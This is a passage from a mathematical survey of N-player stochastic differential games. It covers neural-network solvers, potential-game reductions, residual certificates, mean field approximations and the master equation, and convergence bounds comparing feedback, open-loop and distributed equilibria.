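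Dynamic games are harder because their best responses involve unknown value functions as well as current actions. Hu and colleagues use a separate network at each time step and treat each step as a static approximation problem. The theorem also requires several numbers per player in each layer, while the version of the network they focus on has only one. On three differential games, the graph-based networks performed about as well as fully connected ones with many more weights. Standard graph convolutional networks, which share weights among all players, were less stable in training. In earlier work, they proved that fictitious play converges for linear-quadratic games on graphs if the parameters are small enough, with a threshold that does not depend on N.

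### Turning the game into one minimisation

Some games reduce to a single control problem. Suppose there is a function Φ of the whole strategy profile such that, whenever one player deviates, the change in that player's cost differs from the change in Φ by at most α. The game is then an α-potential game. If a profile a comes within η of the minimum of Φ, then for every deviation β of player i,

J^i(a) − J^i(β, a^{-i}) ≤ Φ(a) − Φ(β, a^{-i}) + α ≤ η + α.

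The profile is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = η + α. The 2026 paper *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* applies this idea to linear-quadratic games.

The flocking game has an exact potential, with α = 0, if the players use open-loop or distributed strategies:

Φ = E[ ½ Σ_j ∫_0^T (a^j_t)² dt + (λ/2)(1 − 1/N) Σ_j (X^j_T − X̄_T)² ].

Differentiating the terminal term of Φ with respect to x^i gives λ(1 − 1/N)(x^i − x̄), which is also the derivative of player i's own terminal cost. With open-loop strategies, the other players' states do not change when i deviates, so the change in Φ equals the change in J^i. Minimising Φ over these strategies therefore gives the open-loop equilibrium found earlier. With feedback strategies, the other players react to a deviation and their effort costs change, so Φ is no longer an exact potential.

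Minimising over distributed strategies makes the computation much smaller, since each rule depends only on time and one player's position. In the flocking game, player i's problem is then to steer towards a fixed target, with λ replaced by λ(1 − 1/N)². The target is the average of the other players' expected final positions. A grid with 50 points per player needs only 50N values at each time, so the number of values grows linearly with N rather than exponentially. However, the result is an equilibrium only among distributed strategies.

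Symmetry makes this possible. Suppose player i instead has terminal cost ½Σ_j w_ij (x^i − x^j)², where w_ij measures how much player i cares about the distance to player j. If w_ij = w_ji for every pair, adding up the costs of all pairs, each counted once, gives an exact potential. If not, one can use the average of the two weights. If the expected squared distance between any two players is at most R² under every permitted strategy, then α is at most

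¼ R² max_i Σ_j |w_ij − w_ji|.

One can compute this bound before solving the game. If α = 0 and players learn by taking turns to improve their strategies, every improvement lowers the potential Φ, so their strategies cannot cycle. The game with rotating actions has no exact potential, because player 1's cost contains θa^1a^2 and player 2's contains −θa^1a^2.

### Small residuals and small gains

When there is no exact solution for comparison, one can judge the computed rules by how much each player could gain by deviating from them. One can estimate this gain by fixing the other players' rules and solving player i's control problem again. Any improvement found is a lower bound on the possible gain. Finding none is weaker evidence, because a better search might succeed.

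The verification theorem provides an upper bound. Let û^i be smooth approximations of the value functions, and let the rules â solve the static game with their gradients. Insert û^i and â into the Nash system, and let δ_1 be the largest absolute value of the resulting error, called the residual, over all times, states and players. Let δ_2 be the largest error in the terminal condition. Applying Itô's formula as before shows that player i's cost under â is at most û^i + Tδ_1 + δ_2, while the cost of any deviation is at least û^i − Tδ_1 − δ_2. No player can therefore gain more than

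2(Tδ_1 + δ_2).

A large residual need not mean a large gain. If û^i is the true value function plus a rapidly changing function of time alone, the residual can be large even though the gradients, and therefore the rules, are exact.

The reverse problem is more serious in practice, because training usually reduces the average residual, but the bound uses the largest. Suppose the residual is 10 on 1% of the region and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.1, but a player who can steer the state into that 1% and keep it there for one unit of time might gain about 10.

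Adams, Cullen and Alpcan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games*, compute such a bound for pursuit games without noise. They represent the value functions by physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to minimise the squared residual at randomly chosen times and states. The algorithm alternates between updating all the players' actions from the current gradients and retraining the networks with those actions fixed. The verification program ∂-CROWN then bounds the residual over an entire box of times and states, not just at the sampled points.

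The first test has one pursuer and one evader in three-dimensional space, with T = 10 and a known solution. The certified residual is at most 0.023 and the terminal error at most 0.43. The value function is therefore accurate to within about 0.66, and no player can gain more than about 1.3 by changing strategy alone. The second test has three pursuers and one evader who control their accelerations, so the state has 24 dimensions. The certified bound on the gain is about 22, while a figure based on average training residuals is 0.059.

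The smaller number does not bound the gain of a player who seeks out the network's errors, although Adams and colleagues take it as confirmation that the approximation is good. The true gain could be anywhere between zero and 22. This game has quadratic costs, so a comparison with the Riccati equations could narrow the range, but they do not report one.

The certificate does not depend on how the networks were trained. To smooth the solutions, Adams and colleagues add an artificial diffusion term that fades during training. As printed, the term has the wrong sign for an equation solved backwards from time T, so it would amplify ripples instead of damping them. The bound is still valid because it includes the term's largest possible effect, whatever its sign. They also prove that the algorithm reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time, but only by assuming that the residuals eventually become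 small enough.

The certificate also covers only deviations that keep the state inside the certified box. Noise would eventually push the state out of any box, so certifying a game with noise would require an additional bound on the cost of leaving it.

### Linear-quadratic benchmarks

Most of the reported accuracies come from linear-quadratic games, or from versions with exponential costs, because these have known solutions. These games test whether a program works in high dimensions, but they are otherwise unusually easy because the exact equilibrium strategies are linear in the state, with coefficients that change smoothly over time. Han and Hu's ten-player networks have about 3,800 weights each, excluding those used for normalisation, far more than the 55 coefficients of a quadratic form in ten variables. Success on such games is little evidence that a method can handle bang-bang strategies,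 whose actions jump, or value functions with sharp features.

These tests also avoid having to choose between equilibria when a game has several. Different initial weights may then lead to different answers, and the error measured against one known equilibrium could be large even if no player can gain by deviating. A bound on that gain is still meaningful, but it does not identify which equilibrium the program has found.

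When the error in the computed actions is small, a player may have less to gain by deviating than the general theorem suggests. With effort cost ½|a^i|² and private states, player i's possible gain equals ½E∫|a^i − β|² dt, where β is the best response to the others' computed rules. If all the rules are within a small distance e of a stable equilibrium, this gain is of order e², whereas Han and colleagues' general estimate gives only order e. The constant multiplying e² can still be large if β is sensitive to errors in the other players' rules.

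### Do neural networks beat the curse of dimensionality?

Hu presented neural networks as a way to overcome the curse of dimensionality for moderately large N. In experiments on some smooth games with 10 to 50 players, training found accurate rules where a grid would be impossible. This supports only a limited version of the claim, because the experiments do not show how the computation needed for a fixed accuracy grows with N across a whole class of games. The 50-bank example also used symmetry to train one network instead of 50.

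Proving the claim for a class of games requires showing that the number of weights, simulated paths and training steps needed to keep every player's possible gain below ε grows at most polynomially in N and 1/ε. The convergence theorem does not settle whether this holds, because it assumes that the networks can represent the solutions and that training finds them. The lower bounds for deterministic algorithms and the multilevel Picard theorems do not settle it either.

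## Approximating a large game by a simpler one

When a game has hundreds or thousands of players, one can avoid the high-dimensional equations by solving a simpler game whose equilibrium approximates that of the original. The most common choice is a mean field game, in which a single player faces a crowd with a given distribution. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, introduced mean field games in the mid-2000s.

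### One player and a crowd

Suppose the players are interchangeable, with private states dX^i = a^i dt + dW^i. Player i has running cost ½|a^i|² + F(x^i, m) and terminal cost G(x^i, m), where m is the distribution that gives each of the other N − 1 players' positions equal weight. To construct the mean field game, fix a distribution m_t for every time t. Solve the control problem of one player who cannot influence m_t. Then require consistency: under the optimal rule, the player's own position X_t must have the distribution m_t at every time. This leads to two equations:

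∂_t v + ½Δv − ½|∇v|² + F(x, m_t) = 0, v(T,x) = G(x, m_T),

∂_t m − ½Δm − div(m∇v) = 0, with m_0 given.

The first equation is the player's HJB equation, which runs backwards from time T. The second is the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a crowd with velocity −∇v and independent noise evolves from its initial distribution. Both equations are on R^d, however many players there are. Each contains the other's unknown, so neither can be solved first, and one usually iterates between them.

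In the flocking game, let z(t) be the crowd's mean position. The player steers towards the fixed target z(T), a problem solved at the start of the report. Averaging the optimal rule over the crowd gives z′ = (z(T) − z)/(1/λ + T − t), and the only consistent solution is a constant mean. The mean field rule is therefore

a(t,x) = (z(0) − x)/(1/λ + T − t).

For λ = T = 1 its coefficient at time 0 is 0.5, the limit of both columns in the earlier table.

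### Why the mean field rule is almost an equilibrium

If all N players apply the mean field rule to their own positions, and their starting points are independent draws from m_0, then their positions remain independent with distribution m_t. By the law of large numbers, the empirical distribution of their positions is close to m_t when N is large. If player i deviates, even to a strategy that uses everybody's position, the others do not react, because their rules depend only on their own positions. Player i's cost is therefore within some small η of what the same strategy would cost against the fixed distribution m_t. The mean field rule minimises the cost against m_t, so player i can gain at most 2η by deviating, and the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2η.

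In the flocking game, a player who sees the others can aim at their actual average instead of z(0). If all players start at the same point and λ = T = 1, this lowers that player's expected cost by about 1/(16N) for large N. With ten players, the reduction is 0.007 out of an expected cost of 0.32.

Lacker's convergence paper proves the general statement for bounded, continuous drifts and costs. The proof also requires the convexity condition mentioned earlier and a Lipschitz condition on how the drift depends on the crowd. The mean field rule need not be continuous.

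### Why the converse is harder

The converse question is whether the exact equilibria of the N-player games approach a mean field equilibrium as N grows. With feedback strategies, unlike open-loop or distributed ones, one player's deviation can change everyone else's actions. Suppose every player moves right at full speed when player 1's state x^1 is positive and left when it is negative. Player 1 can then steer all the others, however many there are. A proof of convergence has to show that equilibrium strategies do not give many players this kind of influence.

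One way is to find a good approximation of the value functions. Let U(t,x,m) be the value at time t of a player at position x when the crowd has distribution m. Pierre-Louis Lions derived an equation for U in his lectures at the Collège de France and called it the master equation. For the model above it reads

∂_t U + ½Δ_x U − ½|D_x U|² + F(x,m) + ∫ [ ½ div_y D_mU(t,x,m,y) − D_xU(t,y,m)·D_mU(t,x,m,y) ] m(dy) = 0,

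with U(T,x,m) = G(x,m). Here D_mU(t,x,m,y) measures the effect of moving the part of the crowd at y: if one of N − 1 players moves from y by a small vector h, U changes by about D_mU·h/(N − 1).

Jackson and Mészáros (2026), in *Unconditional well-posedness of the master equation for monotone mean field games*, describe the expected link to the Nash system as

u^i(t,x) ≈ U(t, x^i, m^{-i}),

where m^{-i} is the distribution of the positions of everyone except player i. To see why, insert the right-hand side into the Nash system. Its derivative in x^j is D_mU/(N − 1), so the sums over the other players become the integral in the master equation. Each second derivative in x^j also leaves a term of order 1/N², and these terms add up to order 1/N. Replacing m^{-j} by m^{-i} causes another error of order 1/N. A smooth U therefore almost solves the Nash system.

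In the flocking game, U = ½p(x − m̄)² + q, where m̄ is the mean of m, and p and q are the same functions as for a single player steering towards a fixed target. At any fixed distance from the mean, the exact N-player value functions differ from U by order 1/N.

In *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015), Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions carried out this programme. They proved that the master equation is well-posed, with or without common noise, and that the solutions of the Nash system converge to U on average. They also proved propagation of chaos: without common noise, the trajectories of any fixed group of players become independent as N grows. These results require monotone costs, which make the mean field equilibrium unique.

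Jackson and Mészáros reverse the argument. They bound the derivatives of the N-player value functions independently of N, extract a convergent subsequence, and show that its limit is a smooth solution of the master equation. In their games, costs can also depend on the other players' actions.

### Several mean field equilibria

Without monotonicity, a mean field game can have several equilibria. Let T = 1, let the crowd start at 0, and give each player the terminal cost ½(x − 4 tanh z)², where z is the crowd's final mean. A player steering towards a fixed target covers half the distance on average, so consistency requires z = 2 tanh z. This equation has three solutions, 0 and about ±1.9. The two nonzero solutions arise because each player wants to move in the same direction as the crowd, so the crowd can move either way in equilibrium.

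Lacker's theorem covers such games if the drift and costs are bounded and continuous, the action set is compact and convex, and the convexity condition holds. If we choose a feedback equilibrium for each N, or an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε tending to zero, then the random distributions of the players' positions have convergent subsequences, and every limit is a weak mean field equilibrium. In a weak equilibrium, the crowd's distribution m_t may be random even without common noise. A player's rule may depend on the past of m_t, and consistency must hold conditionally on that past. The simplest kind is a mixture of ordinary equilibria, such as a coin toss between z = 1.9 and z = −1.9, but some weak equilibria are not mixtures of ordinary ones.

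The proof uses compactness and does not rely on a smooth solution to the master equation. It handles influential players by showing that, in an averaged sense, only a few can be influential at the same time. The theorem also allows path-dependent strategies, including threats to punish a single player who deviates. If players see only one another's positions, such threats cannot sustain any outcome outside the weak mean field equilibria when the population is very large.

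Under monotonicity there is only one weak equilibrium, and the whole sequence converges to it, although the compactness argument gives no rate. *Large population games with interactions through controls and common noise* (2021) proves a similar limit theorem for closed-loop equilibria when players also react to one another's actions. Every weak equilibrium is a limit of approximate open-loop equilibria, but it remains open which ones can arise as limits of feedback equilibria.

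### Bounds for a fixed number of players

Cirant and colleagues compare the feedback, open-loop and distributed equilibria of one game with N players, who need not be interchangeable, without taking the limit. They assume monotone costs and weak interactions. As before, F^i(x) is the running cost of the positions and G^i(x) the terminal cost.

They use two versions of monotonicity. The costs are displacement monotone if

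Σ_i (D_iF^i(x) − D_iF^i(y))·(x^i − y^i) ≥ 0

for all positions x and y, and likewise for G^i. The right-hand side may also be slightly negative, −C_F|x − y|² for F^i and −C_G|x − y|² for G^i. With effort cost ½|a^i|², the requirement is C_G + ½T C_F < 1/T. The flocking game with λ > 0 is displacement monotone. If λ < 0, so that the players want to end up far from the mean, the requirement becomes |λ|(1 − 1/N)T < 1. This is exactly the range in which the open-loop formula stays finite.

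Lasry-Lions monotonicity instead requires

Σ_{i≠j} ξ^i·(D_jD_iF^i) ξ^j ≥ −C|ξ|²

for all vectors ξ, with a small constant C, and likewise for G^i. It ignores how F^i curves in the player's own position and concerns only how the others change a player's incentive to move. It typically holds when players avoid crowds. The flocking game violates it unless λT is small.

To measure the interactions, let δ^i be the largest value of Σ_{j≠i}|D_jF^i|² plus the largest value of Σ_{j≠i}|D_jG^i|². If each of the other players has an influence of order 1/N, so is δ^i. Let δ be the largest of the δ^i. The interactions are weak if δ Σ_i δ^i is small. A similar condition on second derivatives applies to Lasry-Lions monotone costs.

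Let X be the feedback equilibrium and X̃ the open-loop equilibrium, started from the same point and driven by the same noise. Then

E[ sup_t (1/N) Σ_i |X^i_t − X̃^i_t|² ] ≤ (C/N) δ Σ_i δ^i,

where C does not depend on N. With influences of order 1/N, the right-hand side is of order 1/N², so the trajectories differ by order 1/N in root mean square. Without common noise, a similar bound holds for the open-loop and distributed equilibria, with Σ_i κ^i in place of δ Σ_i δ^i. Here κ^i is defined like δ^i, with D_jD_iF^i and D_jD_iG^i in place of D_jF^i and D_jG^i. This gives a difference of order 1/√N.

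The flocking game shows both rates. For 100 players who start at the same point, with λ = T = 1, a player's final positions in the feedback and open-loop equilibria differ by about 0.0006, while those in the open-loop and distributed equilibria differ by about 0.034. The second difference is larger because players in the distributed equilibrium cannot see the random movement of the average, which is of order 1/√N. The theorem does not cover this game because the quadratic costs make D_jG^i unbounded and δ^i infinite.

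The constants depend strongly on the type of monotonicity. Let the private noise be √(2σ) dW^i, so that σ = ½ is standard Brownian motion. Then δ Σ_i δ^i must be at most σ²/C for displacement monotone costs and at most exp(−exp(C(1 + 1/σ))) for Lasry-Lions monotone costs. Even with C = 1 and σ = ½, the second limit is about 2 × 10^{−9}, so if δ Σ_i δ^i were equal to 1/N, the theorem would require about 500 million players. The rate is informative in this case, but the bound is of little use for a game of realistic size.

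### How the proof works

The proof starts with the open-loop equilibrium, which is easier to control. With effort cost ½|a^i|², player i's action is −Y^i, where

dX^i = −Y^i dt + noise, dY^i = −D_iF^i(X) dt + noise, Y^i_T = D_iG^i(X_T).

Start this system from two different points with the same noise, and write Δ for the difference between the two solutions. Applying Itô's formula to Σ_i ΔX^i·ΔY^i gives

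E ∫_0^T |ΔY_t|² dt = Σ_i ΔX^i_0·ΔY^i_0 − E[ Σ_i ΔX^i_T·ΔD_iG^i ] − E ∫_0^T Σ_i ΔX^i_t·ΔD_iF^i dt.

Displacement monotonicity makes the two subtracted terms nonnegative, so a small change in the starting positions changes the actions only a little, and the bound does not depend on N. Under Lasry-Lions monotonicity, this step needs a longer argument.

In the Nash system, D_iu^i satisfies the same equation as the function that gives Y^i from the current positions, except for the reaction term found earlier. In that term, D_ju^i multiplies the change in player j's action when player i moves, so the term is small if D_ju^i stays small for j ≠ i. But bounding D_ju^i requires a bound on the matrix of derivatives D_jD_iu^i, which itself depends on the reaction term.

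Cirant and colleagues break the circle by working backwards from time T. Suppose that on some last stretch of the game the mean square size of this matrix is at most M. Their estimates then give the new bound

C + C e^{CM} δ Σ_i δ^i.

If M = 2C and the interactions are weak enough, the new bound is smaller than M, so the stretch can be extended until it reaches time 0. The private noise is essential because, when one applies Itô's formula to the squared difference between D_iu^i and its open-loop counterpart, the noise produces the squared difference of their derivatives, which is the quantity to be bounded.

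The feedback trajectories therefore solve the open-loop system up to a small error, and by the stability shown in the first step, they stay close to the open-loop trajectories. For distributed equilibria, the error is the difference between D_iF^i(X) and its average over the other players' positions. Those positions are independent, and the variance of this error is at most a constant times κ^i by a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by its mean squared gradient.

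### The smaller system

These bounds justify computing a distributed equilibrium in place of a feedback equilibrium. Let F̄^i(t,x) be the average of F^i when player i is at x and every other player j has an independent position with distribution m^j_t. Define Ḡ^i in the same way at time T. Player i's value function w^i then solves

∂_t w^i + ½Δw^i − ½|∇w^i|² + F̄^i(t,x) = 0, w^i(T,x) = Ḡ^i(x),

and m^i solves the Fokker-Planck equation with velocity −∇w^i. This gives N pairs of equations on R^d. For ten players on a line, with 50 grid points each, it means 1,000 numbers at each time instead of 9.8 × 10^17.

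The averages F̄^i could still be high-dimensional, since they are integrals over the positions of the other N − 1 players. If F^i is a sum of terms that each involve one other player, each average reduces to N − 1 integrals over R^d. Otherwise one can estimate the averages by sampling the positions, which is easy because they are independent. If the players are interchangeable, all N pairs are the same, and for large N they are close to the single pair of the mean field game.

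The approximation error may still matter for moderate N. In the flocking game with ten players, the final positions under distributed and open-loop controls differ by about 0.1, while a player typically ends about 0.7 from its starting position. For games of this size, a neural solver for the full Nash system may be more accurate.

### Networks and shrinking noise

The weak interaction condition allows interactions stronger than order 1/N. If each player's cost depends on the average over D neighbours in a network, then δ Σ_i δ^i is of order N/D², and the feedback and open-loop trajectories differ by order 1/D. The condition holds for large N if D grows faster than √N. With 10,000 players, each should have many more than 100 neighbours.

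Cirant and colleagues prove that such games, started from independent and identically distributed positions, also converge to the ordinary mean field game, as if everybody interacted with everybody. The costs must be monotone uniformly in N, which depends on the network as well as on F and G, and each player's total influence on the others must stay bounded as N grows. If the network looks the same from every player's position, D still only has to grow faster than √N. For other networks in up to three dimensions, their bound for each player requires D to grow faster than N^{2/3}.

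Cirant and colleagues leave open whether the √N condition is necessary, and call this perhaps their most interesting open question. Lacker and Soret's results on the flocking game suggest that it is enough for D to tend to infinity, however slowly. Cirant and colleagues point to a step in their proof that may lose a factor of √N, where they bound the largest stretching factor of a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

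The same bounds show how fast the private noise may vanish as N grows. With influences of order 1/N and displacement monotone costs, the requirement δ Σ_i δ^i ≤ σ²/C holds for large N if σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, which means that the noise amplitude √(2σ) shrinks more slowly than N^{−1/4}. As N grows and σ vanishes at such a rate, the feedback equilibria converge to the equilibrium of a mean field game without private noise. Cirant and colleagues expect the problem to be much more subtle for Lasry-Lions monotone costs and leave it to future work.

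### Reacting to the others' actions

In many markets the price depends on how fast everyone is trading, so a player's cost depends on the others' actions as well as their positions. Each player's best action then depends on the distribution of the actions the others take at the same moment. Lam and Mészáros prove that such games have exactly one distributed equilibrium, even without noise, if the costs satisfy a suitable form of displacement monotonicity.

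If N interchangeable players have starting positions with the same distribution and finite moments of some order above four, their trajectories and actions differ from their mean field game counterparts by at most order N^{−1/4} in up to three dimensions, and N^{−1/d} in d > 4 dimensions. These rates reflect how well N random points represent a distribution in R^d, and they allow for costs that depend on the whole distribution. The flocking cost depends only on the mean, so the error is smaller, of order 1/√N.

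### Linear-quadratic comparisons

In linear-quadratic games, one can follow the exact equilibria as the number of players, N, grows. Liang, Wang and Zhang (2025) did this for interchangeable players in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*. The Riccati equations for open-loop and feedback equilibria differ at finite N, but they lead to the same rule in the limit and are solvable for large N under the same conditions. Liang and colleagues note that starting from the mean field game would hide the difference, because a single player facing a fixed crowd does equally well with either kind of strategy.

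In September 2026, Cohen and Jian compared the feedback and open-loop equilibria at finite N, for players who need not be alike. They started from a reference game in which no player's cost contains a product of two different players' positions. Other players' positions may still add to player i's cost, but player i cannot influence them. Each player's rule then depends only on their own position, and the two equilibria coincide exactly.

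If the actual cost matrices differ from those of the reference game by at most ε_N in spectral norm, and ε_N shrinks fast enough, then both games have equilibria for large N. The mean squared difference between the two equilibria is at most K N³ ε_N² for every player's position and action. When ε_N is of order N^{−2}, this bound is of order 1/N.

Cohen and Jian allow quadratic costs and prove that the equilibria exist, which Cirant and colleagues assume, but they require much weaker interactions. With the running cost ½(x̄ − x^i)², each of the N − 1 products of x^i with another player's position has a coefficient of about 1/N, so ε_N is at least about 1/√N. Their bound on the difference between the two equilibria then grows like N², although the actual difference tends to zero.

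### Where the approximation breaks down

Feedback and open-loop equilibria can remain different in a large game if a single player influences all the others. For example, consider a game on the time interval [0, T] with T = 1, in which a leader and many followers each have running cost ½a² for effort a. The leader's terminal cost is minus the followers' average final position, and each follower's is ½(x^j − x^1)², where x^1 is the leader's position. In the open-loop equilibrium, the leader takes the followers' actions as fixed and makes no effort. In the feedback equilibrium, the followers react to the leader's position, so the leader moves up at speed (T − t)/(1 + T − t) and ends 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31 higher on average. This difference does not depend on the number of followers. A better approximation keeps the leader as a separate player and replaces only the followers by a distribution.

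If players have strong links to a few neighbours, and the number of neighbours stays bounded as N grows, a player's surroundings do not average out. Distant players may then matter very little, as on the ring in Lacker and Soret's game, so a player can ignore everyone beyond a certain distance and still act almost optimally. Redaelli (2024), in *Short-time existence and uniqueness for some infinite-dimensional Nash systems*, uses this idea and proves that the Nash system for infinitely many players has a unique solution if the game is short and the influences decay fast enough with distance. Longer games would require a notion of monotonicity suited to sparse networks, and Redaelli does not know what it should be.

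Common noise makes the crowd's distribution random, so the mean field equations become stochastic. It also limits distributed strategies. If a shock moves everyone in the flocking game by the same amount, no player has a reason to react, but a player who sees only their own position cannot distinguish it from a private shock. Cirant and colleagues allow common noise when they compare feedback and open-loop equilibria, but exclude it for distributed equilibria because their variance bound relies on independent positions.

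Their theorems also assume that the N-player equations have solutions and, for the Nash system, that the value functions are smooth with bounded second derivatives. Jackson and Mészáros prove existence for the symmetric games they treat, which have private noise and costs that satisfy their monotonicity and regularity conditions. For open-loop equilibria, Cirant and colleagues use equations that every equilibrium must satisfy, but a solution need not be an equilibrium without further convexity. They know of no existence theorem for the Nash system without private noise, even when the master equation has a smooth solution.
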